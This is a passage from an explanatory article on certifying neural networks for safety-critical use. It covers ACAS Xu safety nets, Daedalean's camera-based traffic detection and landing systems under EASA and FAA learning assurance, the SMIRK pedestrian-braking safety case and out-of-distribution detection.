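If engineers cannot prove a network safe, they can build a system that corrects it in flight. Leino and colleagues add a final layer that checks the network's scores against the written properties. When the scores violate a property, the layer rearranges them, keeping as much of the original order as it can. The layer made all 45 networks satisfy the nine properties that can be expressed as an ordering of scores, did not change the chosen advisory on any test input, and took about a quarter of a millisecond. It enforces only the written properties, and since these concern one advisory at a time, it does not rule out the tail chase.

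Because ACAS Xu has a full table, engineers can store every input for which the network disagrees with it, along with the table's advisory. The network combined with these stored entries is called a safety net. In flight, the system uses the stored advisory if there is one for the current input, and the network's advisory otherwise. Damour and colleagues introduced this design for ACAS Xu in 2021, for two aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, but did not publish the details needed to reproduce it.

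Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, have built and released safety nets for both HCAS and VCAS. They trained the networks on every grid point, 2.2 million for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS, and held none back for testing. Overfitting does no harm here because the network only has to memorise a known function, though training this way would be a serious mistake elsewhere. The researchers then ran each network on every grid point and stored the errors.

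| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit into current flight computers and take less than a tenth of a millisecond to produce an answer on a desktop processor. The output is correct even if the network is worse, because a worse network only needs a longer list of errors. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach also meets several of the European regulator's proposed requirements without a separate round of testing.

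The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and the system rounds every real situation to the nearest one. In the HCAS grid, directions are 9 degrees apart and, at long range, distances are 8,000 feet apart. The original table-based system interpolates between neighbouring points, so between them even a perfect safety net may give a different advisory from the original. Damour and colleagues had checked whole regions of the input space, which gives a stronger guarantee. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to future work.

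The guarantee also concerns agreement with the table, which may not keep the aircraft apart. The table comes from a calculation that weighs the probability of a collision against a penalty for alerts, so it accepts some risk. The HCAS version used here fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not complete a closed-loop proof when the speeds were equal.

The safety nets save less memory than they appear to. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a full table-based system needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. Julian and Kochenderfer's tables take 40.6 MB for HCAS and 1.22 GB for VCAS, so the reduction is closer to a factor of nine and five respectively. Those tables also hold a score for every advisory, whereas the safety net returns only the best one. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte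 per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. That is less than the safety nets occupy, although a more compact format could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB.

Compression would matter more at full scale. The ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots and distances up to about 85,000 feet, while HCAS covers a single speed and distances up to 56,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. They warn that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs, and nobody has yet shown that it would fit.

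The methods that try every input work only when there are few possible inputs. Each ACAS Xu network takes just five numbers. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. No table of correct answers could cover them all, so engineers who want to use a network on camera images need other evidence that the network is dependable.

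## Detecting aircraft and runways with cameras: the attempt to certify a network for the cockpit

Pilots flying small aircraft in clear weather avoid each other mainly by looking out the window. Electronic systems such as TCAS help only when the other aircraft carries working radio equipment, and many gliders and drones carry none. Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016, trained a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images. It developed the aeroplane version, PilotEye, with Avidyne, an American maker of cockpit electronics. Avidyne's product sheet, *PilotEye A.I. Vision System* (2023), lists drones, birds and aircraft without position transmitters among the hazards PilotEye should detect.

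Daedalean also built a system that guides landings by camera. Regulators used both products to work out what evidence they would need before approving a learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean published a joint study in 2020 that used landing as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the public version of their second study, which used traffic detection. For the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) took the landing system through the whole process and tested it in flight, as they report in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Daedalean's staff wrote much of this material, and the company withheld parts of the traffic system's safety analysis as confidential.

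### From the camera to the display

The traffic system starts with a 12-megapixel colour camera on the nose of the aircraft. Conventional software masks out any parts of the aircraft in the picture, evens out the brightness and cuts the picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. In each tile, the network draws a box around anything it classifies as an airborne object. It gives each box a category, such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

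A second piece of conventional software, the tracker, links the boxes from successive images into tracks, each of which should correspond to one real object. About once a second, the system sends out a list of tracks with their position, size, estimated time to collision and uncertainty. The cockpit display shows the tracks with different symbols from TCAS traffic. It can also show a magnified picture of each object, so the pilot can see at once whether it is an aircraft.

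The landing system uses two networks. The first finds runways in the full image, and the pilot selects which one to land on. The second receives a 128-by-128-pixel crop around that runway and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the angle between its sides. Conventional software uses these numbers and the runway's real width, taken from a database, to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway. It needs the width because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one further away. The system works in daylight, from about 2 nautical miles away down to 0.3.

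### The hazard of a missed aircraft

Cima and colleagues considered two uses of the traffic system: advising a pilot and supplying data to an autonomous flight computer. They rated the system's failures on aviation's usual scale, which runs from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic.

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, and the system reports it | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if traffic is on a collision course |
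| Detection lost without warning, no traffic on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without warning, traffic on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information that nobody notices | Major, or hazardous if traffic is on a collision course | Catastrophic |

A network that misses a single aircraft on a collision course has much the same effect as an unannounced loss of the whole function. The pilot's presence lowers the rating by one step, which assumes that pilots keep looking out as carefully with the system as without it. In the table, a hazardous failure of the advisory version becomes minor if the system can detect that it has failed.

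### Why nobody can specify an aircraft

The ACAS Xu networks had a table of correct answers to match, but a detector has no comparable reference. One requirement for the second landing network is that it shall output the geometry "corresponding to a runway within the image", without specifying what a runway looks like. The requirements that contain numbers cover only the conditions in which the network has to work. For instance, the brightness of the image must lie between 30 and 140, and its sharpness must exceed 4.5.

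Each tile of the traffic camera's image consists of 786,432 numbers. Only a tiny proportion of the possible combinations could come from a camera over, say, Switzerland, and nobody knows how to describe exactly which ones. In those images, an aircraft may be a white shape against a forest or a dark one against cloud. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel, which is too little information to apply any definition of a helicopter.

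Runways are easier, since international rules standardise their markings, but trees can still hide the corners.

Without a definition of an aircraft or a runway, the network learns whatever features separate the training examples. During development, one of Daedalean's networks consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. The training images had included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a tapering mast that looks somewhat like a cone. On a test flight, the landing system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway. An engineer could add a rule against cones or bridges after seeing these errors, but could not have listed all such objects beforehand.

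### The W-shaped process

Since developers cannot specify the object, the joint studies propose that they specify the data and control how the network learns from it. EASA calls this approach learning assurance. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements leading down the left side to the code and tests leading back up the right. The 2020 study adds a second V for the data and the training, which turns the V into a W, and each step has to produce evidence that an assessor can inspect. EASA says this W-shaped cycle will be key to certifying machine learning.

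| Step | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | Stated operating conditions and performance targets, traced to the aircraft's needs |
| Data management | Proof that the images cover those conditions, that the labels are accurate and that the training and test sets are separate |
| Learning process management | A record of the error measures, targets and candidate networks chosen before training |
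| Model training | A reproducible log of every experiment |
| Learning process verification | The error rate on unseen images and an analysis of the failures |
| Model implementation | A record of each change made to fit the network onto the flight computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | The same error measurements on the flight computer, with its speed and memory use |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the data matched the requirements and that nobody trained on the test set |
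| Requirements verification | Tests of the complete system |

To build the dataset for the landing project, Daedalean's engineers first listed what varies between landings, including distance, approach angle, sun position, season, weather, terrain and runway type. They then collected images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained staff marked the runways in more than 200,000 of these images, taking about 20 seconds for each, or about 1,100 hours in total. The engineers added 30,000 computer-generated images, which have exact labels, and copies of both the real and computer-generated images with altered brightness, rotation and viewpoint. This gave them about 100 million training samples.

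Labels need their own checks. If the annotators always place a runway edge slightly too far left, the network will learn to do the same, and the test score won't reveal the error because the test labels contain it too. Daedalean therefore separated the people who label from the people who use the labels. The development team inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch, but may not correct individual labels. The company permanently stores every file with a digital fingerprint so that an assessor can trace a finished network back to the flights that supplied its images.

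Balduzzi and colleagues trained the network to estimate its own uncertainty. The loss function penalises both large uncertainty estimates and errors that are large relative to the estimated uncertainty. If the estimates are right, about 68% of errors should fall within one estimated standard deviation. They measured this on validation images, which they kept out of training but used to compare versions of the network. The table gives the results for one of the six outputs, the distance in the image between the near end of the runway and the point where its sides would meet.

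| Source of the validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Errors within one stated deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landings also used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Landings at Buochs left out of training | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Landings at Brno left out of training | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways left out of training altogether | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about eleven times as large as on familiar landings, and the network's uncertainty estimates were much too low. The network was only partly trained at this point, so it may well have done better once training was finished. The comparison still shows that testing on images from the same landings as the training images can give a very misleading score.

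A proper test set should measure how well the finished network performs on unseen images. Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect one, explaining that it would be costly and that the system was still in its design phase. The step in the middle of the W that should supply the error rate for the safety assessment is therefore incomplete.

Assessors also want to know why a network succeeds. Engineers can compute which parts of an image most affected the output, and so check that a detection depends on the aircraft and not on its surroundings. Such methods might have explained the traffic cones early. They are less useful for missed detections, which are more dangerous. Cima and colleagues point out that a magnified picture of an aircraft clearly proves a detection correct, but an absence of detections is hard to justify.

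### The network as installed

The verified network usually runs on powerful graphics processors in a laboratory, but an aircraft needs certifiable hardware that responds within a fixed time. To make the network fit, engineers may store its weights with fewer digits or remove connections that contribute little. Either step can change its outputs, so the W-shaped process requires engineers to measure the errors again on the flight hardware or show that the changes preserve performance.

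Flight tests in Florida on 31 March 2021 exposed two problems in the installed system that the network did not cause and that a test of the network alone would have missed. A Cessna flew eighteen approaches over two flights while FAA staff watched. The prototype's computer was so slow that it could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds, and the system briefly lost the runway in sharp turns. On another approach, the system underestimated the distance and altitude because the database contained a slightly wrong runway width.

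The system gave good guidance on most approaches, including those to one runway absent from its training data, despite severe glare. At another unfamiliar runway it worked in two of four approaches. In the other two it could not determine which of two parallel runways was the right one, detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. FAA pilots reported that on the evening flight they could still see the runway when the system could not detect it. Part of that flight took place in light well outside the stated operating conditions, and Daedalean had not yet finished the monitor that should detect unsuitable images. Eighteen approaches can reveal such problems but are far too few to measure a small failure rate.

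### What a generalisation bound can promise

The goal of learning assurance is a mathematical guarantee called a generalisation bound. In the form Balduzzi and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network's average error on unseen inputs exceeds its error during development by less than ε, the generalisation gap.

For a network tested on independent images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. Each image counts as 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let E be the error rate in the test and E* the true rate over all images from the same source. For n images, the inequality states

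P(|E − E*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(40) / 2n) ≈ √(1.84 / n)

With 10,000 images, the gap is about 1.4 percentage points, so a detector that misses 2% of the aircraft in the test may really miss up to 3.4%. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. Reducing it to one in 100,000 takes about 18 billion images. At 20 seconds per label, one person working without a break would need almost 12,000 years to label them.

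Hoeffding's inequality gives a pessimistic bound when errors are rare, because it has to hold for every possible error rate. If a test on 300,000 images finds no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the error rate of one in 100,000. But a detector that looks for distant aircraft in hazy air will make some errors. Even one error in 100,000 images would mean a wrong answer about every five hours, because the landing camera takes six images a second.

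The formula also holds only if the engineers chose the network before looking at the test images. If they try k networks on the same images and keep the best, the 2 in the inequality becomes 2k. With 100 candidates and 10,000 images, the gap grows from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. This is why the W-shaped process keeps the test set away from the developers.

Training itself selects from far more candidates. The second landing network has about 2.25 million weights, which at 32 bits each allow 2 to the power of 72 million possible networks. Entering this number as k, with 200,000 training images, gives a gap of about 1,100 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Theorists have found tighter bounds for trained networks, but a separate test set is a much simpler way to get a useful number.

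Even a tight bound covers only the average error. Suppose one image in a hundred shows an aircraft against dark woodland, and the network misses all of these but no others. Its overall error rate is 1%, which may meet the target, but a pilot who encounters another aircraft over dark woodland gets no warning. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to measure errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions, which requires enough images from each part.

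### Successive video frames

A camera quickly produces many images, but they are not independent. In Florida, Daedalean recorded about 20,000 images during some 40 approaches. Successive images show the same runway from almost the same place, in the same light. In the extreme case, where the network gets either all the images of an approach right or all of them wrong, the 20,000 images amount to about 40 independent observations. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a gap of 21 percentage points instead of about one.

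Whether an error persists depends on its cause, and Cima and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the network fails on an image more or less by accident. Changing a single pixel would correct the error, and the network will probably get the next image right. In the second, the scene is hard or the training data contained few similar scenes, and the network will probably keep failing for as long as the scene lasts.

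The studies' main remedy is to combine images over time, but this works well only against the accidental errors. Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if it misses one aircraft in ten throughout the encounter and always detects the others, the probability stays at one in ten, however many images the tracker combines.

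Daedalean's trackers use several techniques:

- A detection starts a tentative track, which the system shows only after further detections confirm it. This removes most brief false alarms.
- If the network misses an aircraft in a few images, the tracker extends the track from the object's previous motion.
- The landing system averages the outputs of four networks that started training from different random weights. If they disagree strongly, the scene is probably unfamiliar.
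- A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, weighs each new position estimate against the position it expects from the aircraft's motion.

The filter requires that the errors average out to zero, that engineers know their typical size and that one error does not predict the next. A persistent error violates these requirements, and the filter will pass it on as a smooth, convincing but wrong position. The studies therefore recommend that developers find systematic errors and correct them with more training data, or handle the affected conditions in some other way.

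A runtime monitor can reject images that are too dark or otherwise unlike the training data. The next section describes a fuller test of this technique, in emergency braking for pedestrians. Some aviation engineers would go further and certify only a simple monitor and a simple backup, treating the network as untrusted. Cima and colleagues accept this for an experimental taxiing system, in which a monitor stops the aircraft if the network's output conflicts with satellite navigation or a conventional vision program. They doubt that it can work in general, because an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and a monitor that recognises every missed aircraft would itself have to be an excellent aircraft detector. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal how often the network fails. They conclude that the network, tracker and monitor together need a high assurance level.

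### Approval dates that kept moving

Avidyne and Daedalean became partners in 2020. According to Daedalean's roadmap, the certification application followed in December 2021. In April 2022 the FAA produced an issue paper, which records how an unusual product can meet the agency's rules, and EASA opened the corresponding review item. Avionics News (2023) reported in February that PilotEye could be certified and on the market within months. Avidyne was still aiming for a certificate within the year, but its president, Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the system's novelty put the date at some risk.

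By 2024 the expected date had moved to the end of that year or early 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. By June 2025 it had slipped to the end of 2025. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), a rather promotional account, adds that the regulators had completed two of their four audits. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and final readiness in turn, so the regulators probably had yet to examine the verification evidence. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, still described PilotEye as going through certification with both agencies. It is unclear whether either has approved it since.

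The companies are seeking design assurance level C, the middle of the five levels. Aviation normally assigns this level to functions whose failure would be major, and level B to those whose failure would be hazardous. The joint study classified an unannounced loss of traffic detection during a real threat as hazardous, even with a pilot on board. The public cannot check how the companies arrived at level C, because Daedalean withheld that part of the analysis. A plausible reason for level C is that PilotEye supplements the pilot's own lookout and existing traffic systems, so a collision requires several protections to fail together.

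Daedalean's roadmap scheduled level C for 2023 and level B, for systems that control the aircraft directly, for 2024. The higher levels are harder to reach, partly because the permitted failure rate for large airliners falls by a factor of a hundred from one level to the next, from 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure to 10⁻⁷ and then 10⁻⁹. With each step, a test without any errors has to be a hundred times as long, and the number of images required under Hoeffding's inequality grows ten-thousandfold. The software standard DO-178 also requires more thorough tests of the code. At level C, testers have to execute every statement at least once, which a single image more or less achieves for a network. At level A, they have to meet the MC/DC criterion, which is not meaningful for networks. When the flight computer acts on the detections directly, there is also no pilot checking them for mistakes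 first.

Level A is still a research topic. In July 2026 the FAA published a technical report on it, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The report applies a method called overarching properties, which replaces a fixed list of development tasks with an argument. The developer must show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly and that anything else the system does is harmless. This could suit a network better than rules about lines of code, but the developer must still define the right behaviour and support the argument with evidence about rare errors.

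### Rules still in draft

PilotEye's developers applied for approval before general rules for learned components existed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a February 2026 journal paper, attributes the shortcomings of standards such as DO-178 to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

EASA began to address this gap in April 2021 with a concept paper that drew on its work with Daedalean and covered AI that assists a human. A proposed Issue 3 followed in 2026. The concept paper is guidance to help applicants prepare, while binding rules require formal rulemaking. EASA took the first step in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment on the proposal, which covers AI-based assistance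 and teams of humans and AI. That scope includes the advisory version of the traffic detector but not a fully autonomous aircraft.

With this proposal, EASA is also responding to the EU AI Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which obliges the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA therefore proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that aviation authorities could apply within their existing certification system.

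Many of the Act's requirements resemble steps in the W-shaped process. In slides from November 2025, EASA quotes the Act's duty to examine data for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons". A traffic detector's training data might have such a bias if it included too few gliders.

The November proposal is generic. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* announced a second proposal for 2026, which is to write the framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's list of affected rules extends beyond aircraft design to pilot licensing, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic.

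The FAA has handled PilotEye through a project-specific issue paper and has used joint research to prepare its policy. One aim of the landing study was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of FAA certification. Balduzzi and colleagues mapped the steps of the process to the objectives of DO-178 and concluded that the process provides the elements of a complete safety assessment. That conclusion is Daedalean's, and the FAA states in the report that the document is not FAA policy.

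Both regulators have a stake in a common industry standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for American and European aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and then began work on a development standard (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe). Balduzzi and colleagues expected the standard by the end of 2022, but the committee did not open a draft for public comment until August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

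That date has passed as well. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December, and gives 7 December 2026 as the date of the committee's next meeting. Until the standard is published and the regulators recognise it, a company with a learned component has to agree with each regulator, project by project, on what evidence will be enough.

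## Emergency braking for pedestrians: a complete safety case for one network

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Car makers rarely disclose which parts of these systems are learned, so outsiders can seldom examine the safety evidence for a network in a car on sale. The evidence for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, is public. A research institute and several engineering companies in Sweden built SMIRK and released the code, the images and a complete safety case, which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

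A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers usually start from one overall claim and split it into smaller claims until each is supported by concrete evidence, such as a test result. This works in aviation or nuclear power because engineers understand the components well and can specify what each should do.

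In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for assuring learned components. Its six stages, which are much like aviation's learning assurance, cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They produce 34 documents that support a single argument. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply the whole method without its inventors. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists other driving systems that researchers have assured with AMLAS or similar methods, including the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo software.

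### From the radar to the brakes

SMIRK uses a radar, a camera and two neural networks:

1. The radar detects an object ahead. Conventional software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction.
2. If less than four seconds remain, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a detector called YOLOv5s, a freely available network with about 7.5 million weights. It draws a box around anything it recognises as a pedestrian.
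3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. This is the out-of-distribution check.
4. A few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes with full force. Otherwise it does nothing and leaves the braking to the driver.

Borg and colleagues chose a narrow, easy operational design domain so that they could finish the safety case, which was still large. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

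### Hazards and requirements

The team identified two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when it should not, which engineers call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal than ghost braking, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. Under ISO 26262, the integrity level depends on both severity and controllability, so ghost braking could well receive the stricter level.

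Three car industry standards are relevant to a component like this. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and requires development practices that match the integrity level. A detector that misses a pedestrian because the training images contained nobody similar has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, show that the system handles the known ones, and estimate the risk from those they have not discovered.

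Neither standard explicitly mentions neural networks, as Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses them directly. It treats poor generalisation and poor robustness as safety problems and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data.

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned the "if" into a requirement to recognise pedestrians, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement does not fully capture the "only if", because a real pedestrian may look unlike anyone in the training data, and another object may closely resemble a pedestrian.

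Borg and colleagues derived six measurable requirements from these two. Most apply within 80 metres, roughly the distance a car covers in four seconds at 70 km/h. The main one is to recognise pedestrians with 93% accuracy. They took this figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was feasible for SMIRK. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents, so a network that meets it might not be safe enough for a real road.

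### Simulated data and training

The simulator has eight suitable human figures. The team recorded each one in 616 scenarios, crossing the road at various speeds, angles and distances or moving along it. They also recorded 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent everything that should not trigger braking. The simulator marks exactly which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so the team didn't have to label the images by hand.

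AMLAS requires separate data for development, the developers' own tests and final verification. The team used different pedestrian figures in each set, so the detector could not pass by memorising the ones it was trained on.

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
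| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The separation between training and verification data is sound, but it leaves very little variety in each set. The detector was trained to recognise pedestrians from images of three people. The 208,884 verification images show only three other people, so they are weak evidence of how well the detector would detect the range of people on a real road.

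The data also had to be balanced. Adult men make up 57% of the pedestrians killed in Sweden. The team made half of the simulated pedestrians men and included a larger share of women than in the accident statistics. The simulator limited further balancing because all its children are boys and all its road workers are men.

During training, the team used all the images from a given scenario either to adjust the weights or to check progress, because neighbouring images are almost identical. They found that the detector could not tell people from simple shapes unless some of the images showed cylinders.

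The out-of-distribution check uses an autoencoder, a network in two parts. The first part compresses the picture in the detection box to 1,024 numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training teaches the autoencoder to rebuild the development images, so it should do worse on anything unfamiliar. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the n original pixel values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x′ᵢ:

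e = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects the detection if the error e exceeds 0.004. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background filled so much of it that replacing a person with a cone barely changed the error. Even with cropped images, the check could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images showed anyone so near. SMIRK therefore switches the check off within 10 metres. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

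### Verification results

Engineers from a company that had not developed the network carried out the verification. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half of the total area that the two boxes covered together.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
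| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the other two requirements. Its error in locating a pedestrian never exceeded 13 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and it never took longer than 52 milliseconds to process an image, against a limit of 100.

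Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the fourth row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the verification used a limit of 3%. The complete system reaches 2.3%, so it meets only the looser limit. The first row understates the system's performance because the calculation also counts images without a pedestrian. The complete system recognises 98% of the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres.

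The detector alone produced too many false detections. Within 80 metres, the check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Judging by the separate counts for men, women and children, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%, were of the construction worker. No construction worker appears in the development images, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed his clothing poorly. Road workers are part of the operational design domain, however, and because SMIRK never re-evaluates a rejected object, one false rejection could cancel emergency braking for such a person.

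Another weakness is not visible in the averages. The complete system missed the pedestrian in 22% of images where the person was only partly in the picture, entering or leaving at its edge. Such a person may be about to step in front of the car.

Most of the 23 remaining false detections were of distant children whom the detector had found but enclosed in a badly fitting box. Braking for such a child would be correct. Even within the project, Borg and colleagues had to spend considerable time explaining to newcomers how a detected pedestrian could count as a false detection.

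### Tests of the complete system

For the deployment stage, the team tested whether SMIRK brakes. They divided distance, speed, direction and appearance into a few ranges each, which gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians. They chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of ranges, and ran each again with random changes of up to 10%. They did the same with 13 scenarios for the geometric shapes.

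SMIRK braked for the pedestrian every time and never braked for a shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 basic scenarios. In one of the other two, it slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at almost full speed. Full braking over that distance should normally remove more than half of the speed, so the brakes may have acted late, although the log shows no delay between the radar's warning and the brake command.

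Fifty runs are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of real encounters, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to start braking in fewer than about 6% of such encounters. Testing every pair of ranges also does not test every combination of three or more, such as a distant construction worker running towards a fast car.

### From the simulator to a real road

The evidence concerns simulated pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Almost nothing varies in the simulated scenes except the clouds and the objects that the scripts place on the road. On a real country road, the detector might mistake gateposts, shadows, deer or plastic bags for people. Borg and colleagues did not find a way to specify which objects besides pedestrians a simulated data set should contain.

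The simulated radar is also simplified. Every person has the same radar signature, and every shape has a signature like that of a sphere. A real radar may respond differently to a child, or fail to separate a person from a metal fence. SMIRK looks for a pedestrian only after the radar has reported an object, so if the radar misses someone, even a perfect detector would not help.

In earlier work, members of the team ran very similar braking scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, so a more realistic simulator would not resolve this by itself. The team expects SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car but expects the most change in the data and deployment stages, which provide most of the evidence about the conditions in which the network has to work.

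The safety case is useful to a car maker because it shows how much work a complete argument takes, even for an almost empty road. Everything in it is also public, so other engineers can find faults, such as the two different limits for repeated misses.

### How out-of-distribution detection works

An autoencoder is one way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review dozens of such methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Instead of reconstruction error, many detectors use either features from a network's inner layers or its output scores.

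Features are the numbers that the inner layers extract from an image on the way to a decision. Engineers can record the list of features z for every training image, and calculate its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A common measure of how far a new image lies from the training images is the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

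With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With many features, the matrix makes a large change in a highly variable feature count for less than a small change in one that hardly varies. Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training data, and that combining it with this distance improves accuracy.

Output scores are the cheapest option, because the network calculates them anyway. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the raw scores are 5 for a pedestrian, 1 for a car and 0 for a tree. The probability of a pedestrian is then

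e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.98

A low maximum probability suggests that the input is unfamiliar. But the network can be very confident about an object that matches none of its classes well, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, for example, also give a maximum probability of 0.98. Some methods avoid this by using the largest raw score or a combination of all the raw scores. However, one comparison in the review found that no output-based method was best on every data set, and that the plain maximum probability did best overall.

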